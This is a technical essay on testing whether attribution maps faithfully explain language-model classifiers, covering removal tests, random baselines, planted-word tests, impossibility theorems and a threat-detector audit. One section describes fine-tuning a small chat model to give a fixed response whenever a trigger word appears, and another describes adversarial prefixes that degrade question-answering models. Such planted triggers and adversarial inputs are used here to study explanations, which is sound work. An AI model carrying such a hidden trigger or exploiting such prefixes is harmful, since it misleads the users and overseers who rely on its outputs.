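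The scale of the output can distort all three measures. Delaunay gives the example of a medical note with two warning signs of an emergency. Removing one sign lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. Comprehensiveness measured in probability is 0.046, which looks like a failed test, even though removing the sign cut the log-odds by more than a third.

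### What a pass is worth

The keyword model passes these tests as well as any detector could, because its map lists the model's own weights and no other order of removal gives a smaller area. It also passes on messages that it gets wrong. For "My knees hurt tonight", comprehensiveness is 2.0, the same as for the real threat, so the map is faithful even though the model is mistaken. A pass therefore supports the influence claim, that "hurt" influenced this score, but adds no support for the concept claim.

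A detector that is closer to the concept can even do worse. The two other invented detectors from earlier show how, if a tester removes or keeps only one top-scored word:

| Detector | Full message | Without the top word | Top word alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword model | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Needs "I", "hurt" and "you" together | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
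| Needs "hurt" or "kill", and the message has both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The detector that needs three words gets the worst possible sufficiency score whatever the map shows, because no single word is enough. The detector that accepts either word gets the worst possible comprehensiveness score, because removing one word leaves the other. Both poor scores come from the model's rule rather than from a fault in the map.

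Good sufficiency from one word is a reason to doubt that a model has learned the concept. "Kill" on its own isn't a threat, so a detector that had learned the concept should lose most of its confidence when given only that word. But Delaunay found that a model with 0.8 billion parameters, which judged whether emergency patients needed immediate care, was more confident when given only the top-scored words than when given the full note. The average sufficiency was −0.124 for the best method. Delaunay suggests that the filler sentences had reduced the model's certainty. The model answered only 63% of these questions correctly.

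Sarpong and Commey point out that some researchers measure how closely the scores add up to the change in output. This is a weak test of faithfulness, because integrated gradients and Shapley values guarantee this sum and so pass regardless of the quality of the individual scores.

### Comparing with random words

Removing almost any words from a text changes a model's output, so a drop in probability after removing high-scoring words means little without a comparison to removing random words. In one of Delaunay's tests, the small model judged whether one sentence follows from another. Removing the words with the highest Shapley-based scores lowered its probability by 0.664 on average, and removing random words lowered it by 0.195. When a mask placeholder replaced each removed word, the first drop shrank to 0.598 and the random drop grew to 0.297, which narrowed the difference between them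 from 0.469 to 0.301.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build the whole test around this comparison. They keep the top-scored 20% of tokens and compute the share of the prediction that survives:

share kept = [F(kept words) − F(empty text)] / [F(x) − F(empty text)]

They then do the same for 50 random sets of equal size and report the win rate, the percentage of random sets that the map's choice beats. In their example, a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" at 0.78 for "positive" and an empty text at 0.50, a difference of 0.28. "Gorgeous seductive" scores 0.72, which is 0.22 above the empty text, so the share kept is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. If that beats 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%.

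They ran this test on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, four English datasets and two kinds of map. In 18 of the 56 combinations, the map did worse than random words. This happened mostly when the scores came from gradients, which often ranked words like "a" at the start of a sentence highest. Half of the 18 were close to chance, with win rates between 45% and 50%. But a map that is no better than chance is still useless, and the raw scores can hide this. When Basu and Chakraborty tested steps in the written reasoning of larger models, one combination had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 and a win rate of 19%. Removing any of the steps badly damaged the answer, and removing the supposedly important ones did less damage than removing most others.

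### Cut-up text

Even with random words as a comparison, a model trained on sentences may react to the fact that "gorgeous seductive" isn't a sentence, as well as to the missing words. Basu and Chakraborty therefore repeated every test with the removed words replaced by words from other texts in the dataset, excluding any that would give away the answer. The film example became "gorgeous a seductive an", its score fell to 0.61, and the win rate dropped from 92% to 68%.

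For some models, the conclusion reversed when words were replaced with filler instead of deleted. Attention-based maps of Llama-3.2 on a language inference task had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with filler. On long film reviews, the win rate for the same model rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with filler, probably because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves very little that resembles a review. Changing the removal method moved 5 of 28 attention-based results across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. Filler is no more natural than a gap, so neither figure is the true one. They recommend reporting both and trusting a result more when the two agree.

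How much the method of altering the text matters may depend on how the model was trained. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) ranked attribution methods by how many words a tester had to alter before the predicted label changed. For a model fine-tuned on the task, the ranking was similar whether the tester erased words, masked them or rewrote them into realistic text. For an off-the-shelf chat model, only the realistic rewrites gave rankings that agreed with one another. Most of the classic results come from fine-tuned classifiers, so they may not carry over to chatbots used without task-specific fine-tuning.

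### Attempts to repair the test

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model as a remedy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The tester removes the top-scored parts from the training examples as well as the test inputs, then trains and tests a new model on the altered data. Because the new model was trained on inputs with gaps, a fall in its accuracy must come from lost information. Andreas Madsen and others applied the idea to older text models in 2021 and found, according to Bastings and colleagues, that the performance of attribution methods depended on the task.

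Retraining takes a lot of compute, but the bigger drawback is that the tester no longer examines the model that the map explains. Suppose "hurt" and "kill" always occur together in a forum's threats, and a detector relies only on "hurt". If a tester removes "hurt" from every message and retrains the detector, it will learn to use "kill" and lose no accuracy. The test would suggest that "hurt" was unimportant, although the original detector used nothing else. The positions of masked words can also reveal which messages are threats. If a mask replaces "hurt" in most threats and other words in other messages, the retrained detector may learn where masks usually appear in threats.

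A newer method, F-Fidelity (2025), fine-tunes the existing model on altered texts instead of retraining from scratch. Basu and Chakraborty object that this shows whether a map would be faithful if the model could handle altered inputs, but an auditor needs to know whether the map is faithful to the model people are using. Their objection seems right for an audit.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) leaves the chatbot unchanged and trains a separate model to judge how well the chatbot's answers fit their prompts. Training can also include sending the chatbot shortened prompts and updating the separate model on the answers, so that shortened prompts become familiar to it. However, a map made from the separate model is only as good as that model's imitation of the chatbot.

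Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tackle unfair comparisons between methods. They start from an existing test that uses the scores as probabilities: a word with a score of 0.9 stays in the text 90% of the time. The test then measures the distance D between the model's output probabilities for the full text and for the altered text:

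soft sufficiency = [D(all words removed) − D(words kept by score)] / D(all words removed), or 0 if this is negative

soft comprehensiveness = D(words removed by score) / D(all words removed)

In this version, high values are better for both. But a method that gives high scores keeps more words, which can raise its soft sufficiency even if they aren't the right ones. Suppose one map gives "hurt" 0.9 and the other four words 0.4 each, while a second map gives 0.81 and 0.16. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 2.5 words on average and the second 1.45. Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, which they choose separately for each map so that the average score equals a fixed target. With a target of 0.5, α is 1 for the first map and 0.5 for the second, and the two maps become identical.

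On models from the Llama and Mistral families, the paper's own attribution method did well on the corrected comprehensiveness measure, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the test still sets whole word embeddings to zero. Zero embeddings are unlike the inputs an autoregressive model is trained on, whether they are used in this test or as a baseline.

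Madsen and colleagues make that problem part of their definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions. Agreement means that the scores predict what happens when somebody changes the input, to within a tolerance ξ:

|actual change in the logit − change predicted by the scores| ≤ ξ

Validity means that the model has been trained on inputs altered in the same way. Without validity, they argue, agreement proves little.

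The agreement condition is useful because it requires a tester to specify which change the map should predict. In the detector that needs three words, "hurt" has a Shapley value of 1.0, but removing it lowers the output by 3.0. The map underestimates the effect of removal by 2.0, even though it was computed correctly. Madsen and colleagues define their input scores as the change when a mask replaces one token, so those scores predict single replacements perfectly by definition and can be tested only by replacing several tokens at once.

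The validity condition rules out most of these tests for most chatbots, but it allows masking in the diffusion model that Madsen and colleagues built. For other models, a looser version of the condition is still a sensible rule of thumb. Removing "tonight" from the running example is a fair test because "I will hurt you" is an ordinary sentence. Removing "will" leaves "I hurt you tonight", which is also a sentence but is something like a confession rather than a threat.

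### The July 2026 case against perturbation tests

Perturbation tests alter a model's input and observe how the output changes. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that these tests are unreliable for large language models. Their opinion paper is about the explanations chatbots write for their own answers, but researchers use the same tests on attribution maps.

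There are three main objections to testing a map by removing text from the prompt. A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt, so one run before and one run after a removal may differ by chance. Trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can also change an answer. Finally, a chatbot may ignore the text and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still predict a sentiment after a tester removes every word that expresses one, and some answer questions whose text lacks the necessary information.

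The objection about chance is the easiest to answer, because a map usually explains a logit or a probability, which a tester can read directly without sampling an answer. Delaunay repeatedly sent identical requests to models on a local computer and got identical numbers each time. Chance remains a problem for hosted chatbots that return only text. Sensitivity to commas is a more serious objection, but removing random words also disturbs the text, so comparing the map's words with random ones accounts for much of it.

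Stored knowledge is harder to correct for. Suppose a moderator gives a chatbot a famous line from a thriller, and the chatbot labels it a film quotation. It may still identify the line without "kill", so removing that word wouldn't change its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that an unchanged answer can also mean that the explanation was wrong, because it highlighted words the model never used. The unchanged answer alone doesn't show which of these happened. Subtracting the score for an empty text, as Basu and Chakraborty do, corrects for a model's general bias towards one answer, but not for stored knowledge that the remaining words trigger.

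This argument casts much more doubt on failed tests than on passed ones. Stored knowledge tends to shrink the drop caused by removing words. If removing the top words changes the output far more than removing random words does, stored knowledge can't easily explain the difference. Herrewijnen and colleagues also mention that unnatural text can trigger refusals, which could produce large drops for the wrong reason. Testers should therefore read some of the altered answers as well as count them.

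### Planting a word so that the right answer is known

In all these tests, nobody knows what the correct map looks like. Bastings and colleagues got round this by training models to depend on words that they had inserted themselves. Their protocol runs as follows:

1. Choose a rule, such as "the marker #0 means negative and the marker #1 means positive". The markers are new words that occur nowhere in the original data.
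2. Copy some real texts, insert the markers at random positions and set each label by the rule, whatever the text says. Add these copies to the training data, which grows by 20%, and make a test set in which every text contains markers.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Verify that the first model really depends on the markers.
5. Compute maps of that model with every attribution method.
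6. Count how often the markers have the highest scores.

Verification requires two results on the test set with markers. The model trained on mixed data must get nearly everything right, which shows that it has learned the rule. The model trained on the original data must do no better than chance, which shows that nothing else in those texts gives away the label. Across all rules and datasets, models trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% right and models trained on the original data got 50%, so both conditions held. Learning the rule lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the models still worked as classifiers.

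The two steps prove that the markers decide the label, which is enough for a test of which words rank first. Other words, such as "wonderful", may still nudge the score. Bastings and colleagues also tried test sets in which the markers always contradicted the text's original label, and got very similar results.

They used three rules. In the simplest, one marker determines the label. In the "word in context" rule, the marker determines the label only if a second marker is also present. In the "ordered pair" rule, both markers are present and their order determines the label. For the two-word rules, they also scattered single markers through ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't predict the label from one marker alone.

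The main measure is precision, the share of the k top-scored words that are planted words, where k is the number of planted words in the rule. These are the results on SST2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, for BERT and for an LSTM:

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
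| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline (unknown-word token for the LSTM) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
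| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The figures for integrated gradients are for maps of the logit. On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline missed the planted word in 71% of the sentences, although that word alone decided the label. The cruder gradient norm found it 99% of the time. With the zero baseline, integrated gradients did exactly as well as gradient times input in all nine combinations of rule and dataset, so averaging over hundreds of steps did not improve the result.

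The methods rank differently depending on the rule and the model. Padding is the best of the three baselines for a single word in BERT and the worst for an ordered pair. The gradient norm is the best method for BERT and the worst for two-word rules in the LSTM, where a precision of about 0.50 suggests that it usually found one planted word but missed the other. A second measure shows how far down the ranking the missed word was by giving the average number of words a reader must check, starting from the top, to find all the planted words. On a set of Wikipedia comments with the word-in-context rule, this average was 26 for the LSTM and 2 for BERT.

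Small changes to a method's settings also affected the results. Averaging the entries of the gradient, instead of taking its norm, cut precision on BERT from 0.99 to about 0.42 for a single planted word. LIME found the planted word in 98% of the Wikipedia comments when it used 1,000 altered copies of each text, and in 67% when it used 100. Bastings and colleagues suspect that shortcuts between BERT's layers make its gradients less noisy than the LSTM's, but they didn't test this. Each figure comes from one training run.

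The planted-word test shows whether a method can find the words in a keyword rule or a simple two-word combination. This makes the test more useful for catching shortcuts than for showing that a model has learned a concept.

### Planted words in newer models

BERT and LSTMs are old, and later tests don't simply confirm the ranking. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small chat model, to give one fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They made two versions, one of which obeyed the trigger more reliably but lost more of its other abilities. For each method, they measured what share of the map's score fell on the trigger:

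| Method | Ordinary version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Word removal | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Shapley values, by regression | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.01 | 0.04 |

Integrated gradients came last again, this time with an empty or white-space token as the baseline. The method gave exactly the expected scores on small hand-built networks that computed "and" and "or", so its arithmetic isn't at fault. Lee and colleagues suspect that the problem is the straight path it follows from the baseline to the input, as Sanyal and Ren did. The gradient norm, which did best on BERT, was not among the five methods, so this test doesn't show whether it works as well on other models.

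The low scores for the ordinary version are hard to interpret because the maps may have missed the trigger, or the model may not have depended on it consistently. Bastings and colleagues use their verification steps to tell these explanations apart. Word removal also had an advantage in this test, because removing a single word can reveal a rule that depends on that word.

In November 2026, Delaunay planted words by writing the rule into the instructions, without any training. The models had to classify a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained a code word such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Some of the 86 cases required two code words together, and others accepted any one of several. The smallest model followed only 33.7% of the rules, and a map is not wrong to miss a rule that the model does not follow.

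Interactions between words are harder to measure under rules that accept any one of several words, because once one code word has pushed the probability close to 1, another can't raise it much. Calculations on probabilities correctly detected how the words interacted in 57% to 82% of these cases, depending on the model, compared with 89% to 100% for the same calculations on log-odds. Word removal's perfect score on Llama wouldn't carry over to such rules, for the same reason the method failed on the detector that accepts either "hurt" or "kill".

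### Hate speech detectors and a few toxic words

Removal tests on real hate speech show how easily a good result can be misread. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, fine-tuned three language models to recognise hateful posts. They replaced the top-scored words with blanks and measured the fall in accuracy, in per cent. They compared integrated gradients with two methods that follow how a model's internal state changes from word to word, one based on principal components and the other their own:

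| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 50.7 | 57.0 | 34.8 |
| Principal components | 56.9 | 47.8 | 51.2 |
| DMDINTEL | 45.5 | 44.3 | 44.5 |

On hateful posts, integrated gradients had the largest drop on Qwen, the second largest on Llama and the smallest on Mistral. The Mistral result doesn't fit Joshi and colleagues' statement that integrated gradients achieves high drops on hate speech. They add that it often marks only a narrow set of toxic keywords and misses words that matter through their context. They also write that their own method consistently ranks first or second, but on hateful posts it came last on Llama and Qwen.

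The evidence that the keywords are too narrow is also weak. It comes from a comparison with words that another language model, GPT-4.1, ranked as important for the label. The ten top-scored words from integrated gradients included 60% to 62% of those words, against 64% to 65% for DMDINTEL. On Llama, the difference is one word in every five posts. GPT-4.1 had no access to the internals of the three detectors, so the comparison measures plausibility. If blanking out a few slurs ruins a detector's accuracy, a map that marks only those slurs may be right about that detector. A broader map may include words that people find relevant but the detector barely uses.

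Other evidence supports treating faithfulness to the model and agreement with human highlights as separate standards. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) found that integrated gradients caused the largest drops on both of its datasets, but LIME agreed best with human highlights on the one with posts that mix Hindi and English. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between win rates and human highlights for three models on the language inference task.

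Even a large, undisputed drop would not settle whether the model has learned the concept of hate speech, because removing a slur can also make the post harmless. If the slur was the only hateful part, a detector that had learned the concept should change its answer, but so would a keyword model. The drop is about equally likely under both explanations, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

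## Do the scores predict what happens when the text is changed?

Removing a slur from a hateful post tests one change to one text. People who read attribution maps usually expect them to predict the effects of many other changes, but two of the most widely used attribution methods cannot guarantee even simple predictions. For example, if "hurt" has a high positive score, readers expect a milder verb in its place to lower the threat score. If "tonight" scores near zero, they expect replacing it with "tomorrow" to make no difference. These predictions matter because the claim that a model has learned a concept applies to new texts like these.

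### Equal scores and opposite slopes

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. With a linear method, if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the popular form of Shapley values, have both properties.

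The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough to include continuous piecewise linear functions, which neural networks of moderate size can represent. The baseline must lie outside the range of small changes the reader is asking about, as an empty or masked text nearly always does.

Suppose a reader wants to know whether the output rises or falls when one input increases slightly, and may use any rule at all to turn the scores into an answer. The rule's specificity is its lowest chance of answering "rises" for any model whose output rises. Its sensitivity is its lowest chance of answering "falls" for any model whose output falls. The theorem states that

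specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin without looking at the map gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee better. The same holds for other questions about small changes, such as whether the output depends on the input at all.

Two small functions show why. Imagine a detector with a single input t, which measures how violent the verb is, from 0 at the baseline to 1 for the verb in the message. One version of the detector computes f(t) = t. The other rises as 3t until t = 0.5, where it reaches 1.5, and then falls as 2 − t:

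| Violence of the verb, t | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the first detector | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Output of the second detector | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1 |

Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the message. Since there is only one input, completeness forces its score to be 1 for both detectors, so a reader who has only the score cannot tell which detector produced it. For the second detector, the gradient is 3 for half of the way and −1 for the other half, which averages 1. But at the message itself, the first detector's slope is 1 and the second's is −1, so a slightly milder verb, at t = 0.9, lowers the first output to 0.9 and raises the second to 1.1.

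The general proof works the same way. It keeps the model's behavior near the message fixed and changes the function somewhere between the message and the baseline to give the score any chosen value. Linearity extends this to texts with many inputs, because the proof can use models in which only one input affects the output. An input can therefore have a positive score even if increasing it doesn't raise the output, or a score of zero even if it does affect the output.

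Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for inputs that vary continuously, but they note that the argument also works for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A position in a sentence seems to qualify, since it can hold any of thousands of words. If the only choice were between "hurt" and nothing, the score of a one-word message would be enough to predict the effect of changing it. But the claim that a model has learned a concept also concerns "harm", "tickle" and every other word that could stand there.

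### Worst cases and ordinary ones

One reply is that the theorem describes a worst case. Nobody trains a detector to fool attribution methods, and a detector that reacts most strongly to moderately violent verbs would be strange. That reading is fair, because the theorem rules out a guarantee but does not show that scores are usually misleading.

Bilodeau and colleagues answer it by averaging over models. They take the functions f(x) = axⁿ − x, draw a from a bell curve centred on zero, and compare the signs of the score and the slope at x = 1. For suitable baselines, the signs disagree between a quarter and half of the time. For example, if n is 2 and the baselines are symmetric around zero with an average square of 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. At a = 1, the score is −0.6 but the slope is 1. The signs disagree whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30%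 of the time.

These simple functions did not come from training, so the team also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables of facts about things such as wines or credit applicants, and three were image collections. The team tested whether the scores could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by changing the feature and running the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables but no better than chance on images.

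So the failure doesn't require a contrived model. How often it affects maps of language models is still unknown, because none of the eight datasets contained text. Single pixels are also an unusually hard case, since one pixel rarely has much effect on an image classifier's output, while one word can reverse the meaning of a message.

The same paper proves that a simpler method, changing the input and running the model again, does work. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its input, and an auditor wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. The chance of detecting a real effect after n random tries is at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 92% after five tries. For ten features that may act together, a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 tries. An auditor can therefore test one word in a few runs, but testing every combination of words takes many more,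 so auditors need some way to choose which changes to try.

### Two documentaries that could have been romances

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) ran the closest test for language models of whether maps predict the effects of edits, in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*. They studied a model based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that answers questions about passages of text. Some questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer requires facts from more than one passage. One asked whether two films were both documentaries, and the model correctly answered "yes". Integrated gradients gave high scores to both occurrences of "documentary" in the passages, so a reader would naturally conclude that the model had compared the two films.

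Ye and colleagues then wrote counterfactual texts, which are realistic edits of an input. They changed one "documentary" to "romance", then the other, then both. The model answered "yes" every time, so it wasn't comparing the words the map had highlighted, even though those were exactly the words a careful reader would use.

To see how common this was, they took 50 yes-or-no questions that compare two things and wrote counterfactual versions for each, which gave 200 texts in all. For each question, they added up the scores of the words being compared. A sum above some threshold counted as a prediction that at least one edit would change the model's answer. They also tried methods that score pairs of words, including their own, which applies a procedure like integrated gradients to the model's attention links one layer at a time:

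| Basis for the prediction | Correct predictions | Ranking measure |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the more common outcome | 52% | none |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 64% | 49.8 |
| LIME | 72% | 73.6 |
| SHAP | 72% | 70.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 72% | 75.2 |
| Pairwise scores, their own method | 84% | 87.9 |

The percentages in the middle column are too high, because Ye and colleagues set each threshold to the value that gave the best accuracy on the same 50 questions. The confidence row shows roughly how much this helps. The ranking measure is the chance, in per cent, that a question whose answer changed gets a higher value than one whose answer didn't. The model's confidence scored 49.8, no better than chance, yet choosing the best threshold still raised its accuracy from 52% to 64%. The word scores' 72% should therefore be compared with a figure nearer to 64% than to 52%, and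 the difference between 72% and 64% is four questions out of 50.

On the ranking measure, which needs no threshold, the word scores clearly beat chance. They contain some information about what edits will do, but too little to rely on for any one question. Pairwise scores did better here, probably because the questions are about a relation between words. But another pairwise method, Archipelago, reached only 56%, so scoring pairs is not enough by itself. The pairwise advantage also nearly disappeared on two other kinds of question, where the edit added a sentence meant to distract the model. The best word scores predicted the model's behaviour 76% and 68% of the time, compared with 78% and 70% for Ye and colleagues' method.

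Some edits changed the answer for reasons that word scores could not show. For example, reordering the passages often changed it, presumably because the model had learned that answers tend to come early.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used a second language model to predict how a question-answering model would respond to altered questions, with and without an explanation of its original answer. Explanations that listed single high-scoring words barely improved the predictions and sometimes made them worse, apparently because a word without its context gives too little information about how the model used it.

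### Maps as evidence against understanding

A map can be more useful when it looks wrong, because it can suggest which words to edit. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used integrated gradients to find words that a model should need but seemed to ignore, then edited those words to check. One model, which answered questions about photographs, was asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building" and correctly answered "very". The map gave high scores to only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", and almost nothing to "symmetrical". The model still answered "very" when the team replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", and when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

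They then took all the questions the model had answered correctly and replaced the subject with nouns that tended to get low scores, such as "tweet" or "childhood". On average, 75.6% of the answers stayed the same. This is good evidence that the model often ignored what the question was about, but the percentage doesn't measure how often. The model had to choose from a list of common answers, and a question about the colour of the tweet may give any system little information beyond what is in the picture.

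Their attacks with prefixes used the map in the opposite way, by adding empty phrases made of words with high scores. The phrases don't change what the question means:

| Words added before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| all three of these, counting the worst result for each question | 19% |
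| "tell me", "answer this" and "answer this for me", counted the same way | 46.9% |

The often-quoted fall from 61.1% to 19% is thus the combined result of three attacks, and no single phrase did more than roughly halve the accuracy. The last row is the essential control, because any unfamiliar phrase does some damage. Phrases made of low-scoring words did much less damage than the attack phrases, so the map correctly predicted which additions would hurt most.

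The scores also made useful predictions for a third kind of model, which answers questions about paragraphs. Earlier researchers had fooled such models by adding a misleading sentence to the paragraph. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 of these attempts and checked whether the added sentence left out a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question. The attempts failed 63% of the time when it did and 40% of the time when it didn't.

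The conclusions about photographs only partly carry over to later models. Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, tested the Pythia model on questions from blind people about their own photographs, where "unanswerable" is a permitted answer. When words were replaced so that the question changed its meaning, Pythia mostly gave that answer, which Halbe counts as a sign of robustness. But adding a combination of two empty phrases cut accuracy from 53% to 38%, close to the 35% that the model scored without any question. Pythia called 97% of the questions with added phrases unanswerable, up from 58% of the originals. This weakens the evidence of robustness from word replacement, because a model that calls anything unfamiliar unanswerable would pass that test without understanding the new question.

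An attribution map is easier to interpret when the important words have low scores than when they have high ones. If "symmetrical" has almost no score, a reader can suspect that the model ignores the word, and changing it without changing the answer confirms this. A high score for "documentary" gives the reader no reason to suspect a problem, so only someone who already does will think of editing the text.

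### Four kinds of message

An auditor of the threat detector can make the decisive edits directly. In most messages, violent words and threats occur together, so the test has to separate them. Crossing the two gives four kinds of text:

| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Violent word | I will kill you. | My knees are killing me. |
| No violent word | I know which school your daughter goes to. | See you on Friday. |

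Only the top right and bottom left cells separate a keyword model from a detector with the concept. The auditor needs many messages in each cell, say 50, from several writers and on several topics. At least two people should label them without seeing the detector's output. Each message needs enough context to settle its meaning, since "I know which school your daughter goes to" could also be a friendly remark from another parent.

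A clever set of word combinations could still do well on these four cells. Two kinds of small edit make that harder. Researchers call groups of such edits contrast sets, a name that Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced in 2020 for test examples that people change slightly, usually so that the right answer changes too:

| Edit | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Negation removes the threat | I will hurt you. | I will not hurt you. |
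| Negation creates the threat | You will not get home tonight. | You will get home tonight. |
| Role reversal | My brother will hurt you. | You will hurt my brother. |

The set needs examples where "not" makes a message harmful as well as examples where it makes one harmless. If "not" always made messages harmless, a detector could pass by giving the word a large negative weight, much as BERT exploited "not" in Niven and Kao's argument task. Including both kinds of example prevents this, because the same weight hurts the detector's performance when "not" makes a message harmful.

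Role reversal is the strictest test of the keyword model, because the two messages contain the same words. A detector that only adds up word weights must give both the same score, whatever its weights are, so any difference in score rules out a pure keyword model. A difference doesn't show that the detector has learned the concept, because it may be tiny or in the wrong direction.

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with two other versions. One swapped the roles, and the other used the passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", which changes the order but keeps the meaning. In four older models, including BERT and Llama 2, the internal representation of the original was generally closer to that of the swapped sentence than to that of the passive one, whereas people judged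 the passive to be more similar. These models were trained only to predict words, and the similarity of representations doesn't determine what a detector would output. But a detector can be tested with a passive sentence as well as a reversed one. "You will be hurt by my brother" should score about as high as "My brother will hurt you", and both should score well above "You will hurt my brother".

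The sentence should also be believable with its roles swapped. If a test swaps the roles in "The dog bit the postman", a model can guess who bit whom from what usually happens, without using the grammar. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) separates the effects of grammar and plausibility by using plausible and implausible sentences with identical grammar. A model that relies on typical events instead of grammar will do worse on the implausible sentences.

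The size of an edit can also mislead. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compared changes that reversed the meaning of a decision with rewordings that kept it. The paper measured how far each change moved the text's embedding, a list of numbers representing the whole text. Texts and their reversals, such as negations, had about 72% of their distinct words in common, while texts and their full rewordings had only about 6%. Reversals moved the embedding less than rewordings in all 180 cases, which made the models seem insensitive to changes of meaning. After the researchers balanced the size of the edits, reversals moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

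For the threat detector, balancing means giving each message small and large edits that keep the threat, and small and large edits that remove it. For example, "I will hurt you tonight" needs both "I will hurt you tomorrow", a small edit that keeps the threat, and "I will not hurt you tonight", a small edit that removes it. Without the first edit, we couldn't tell whether a detector that barely reacts to the added "not" is insensitive to negation in particular or to any single-word change.

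### Scoring the test

Before running the detector, the auditor should fix the threshold for flagging a message and the result that will count as a pass. The basic result is the share of messages flagged in each cell. Two averages summarise it:

threat effect = average of (share of threats flagged − share of harmless messages flagged), with and without violent words

word effect = average of (share flagged with violent words − share flagged without them), among threats and among harmless messages

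A perfect detector has a threat effect of 100 points and a word effect of 0. For a detector that flags a message exactly when it contains a violent word, the figures are reversed. These are invented results for three detectors:

| Detector | Violent word, threat | Violent word, no threat | No violent word, threat | Neither | Threat effect | Word effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 80% | 20% | 2% | 18 | 78 |
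| B | 98% | 14% | 82% | 2% | 82 | 14 |
| C, flags violent words only if "I" and "you" also occur | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50 | 50 |

On an ordinary test made up of the first and fourth cells, detectors A and B both get 98% right. They could also produce the same map of "I will kill you". Only the two middle columns show that A mostly follows the words and B mostly follows the threat. The cells belong in the report along with the averages because detector C's middling figures come from one cell with no errors and another in which it misses everything. Testing negated sentences would reveal a further error, since C also flags "I will not hurt you".

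Suppose the auditor requires at least 80% correct answers in every cell and on both kinds of edit. The expected map raised the probability that the detector has the concept from 50% to about 51%. If 80% of detectors with the concept would pass the new test and only 5% of those without it would, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises the probability from the same 50% to 94%. A failure has a ratio of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, and lowers it from 50% to 17%.

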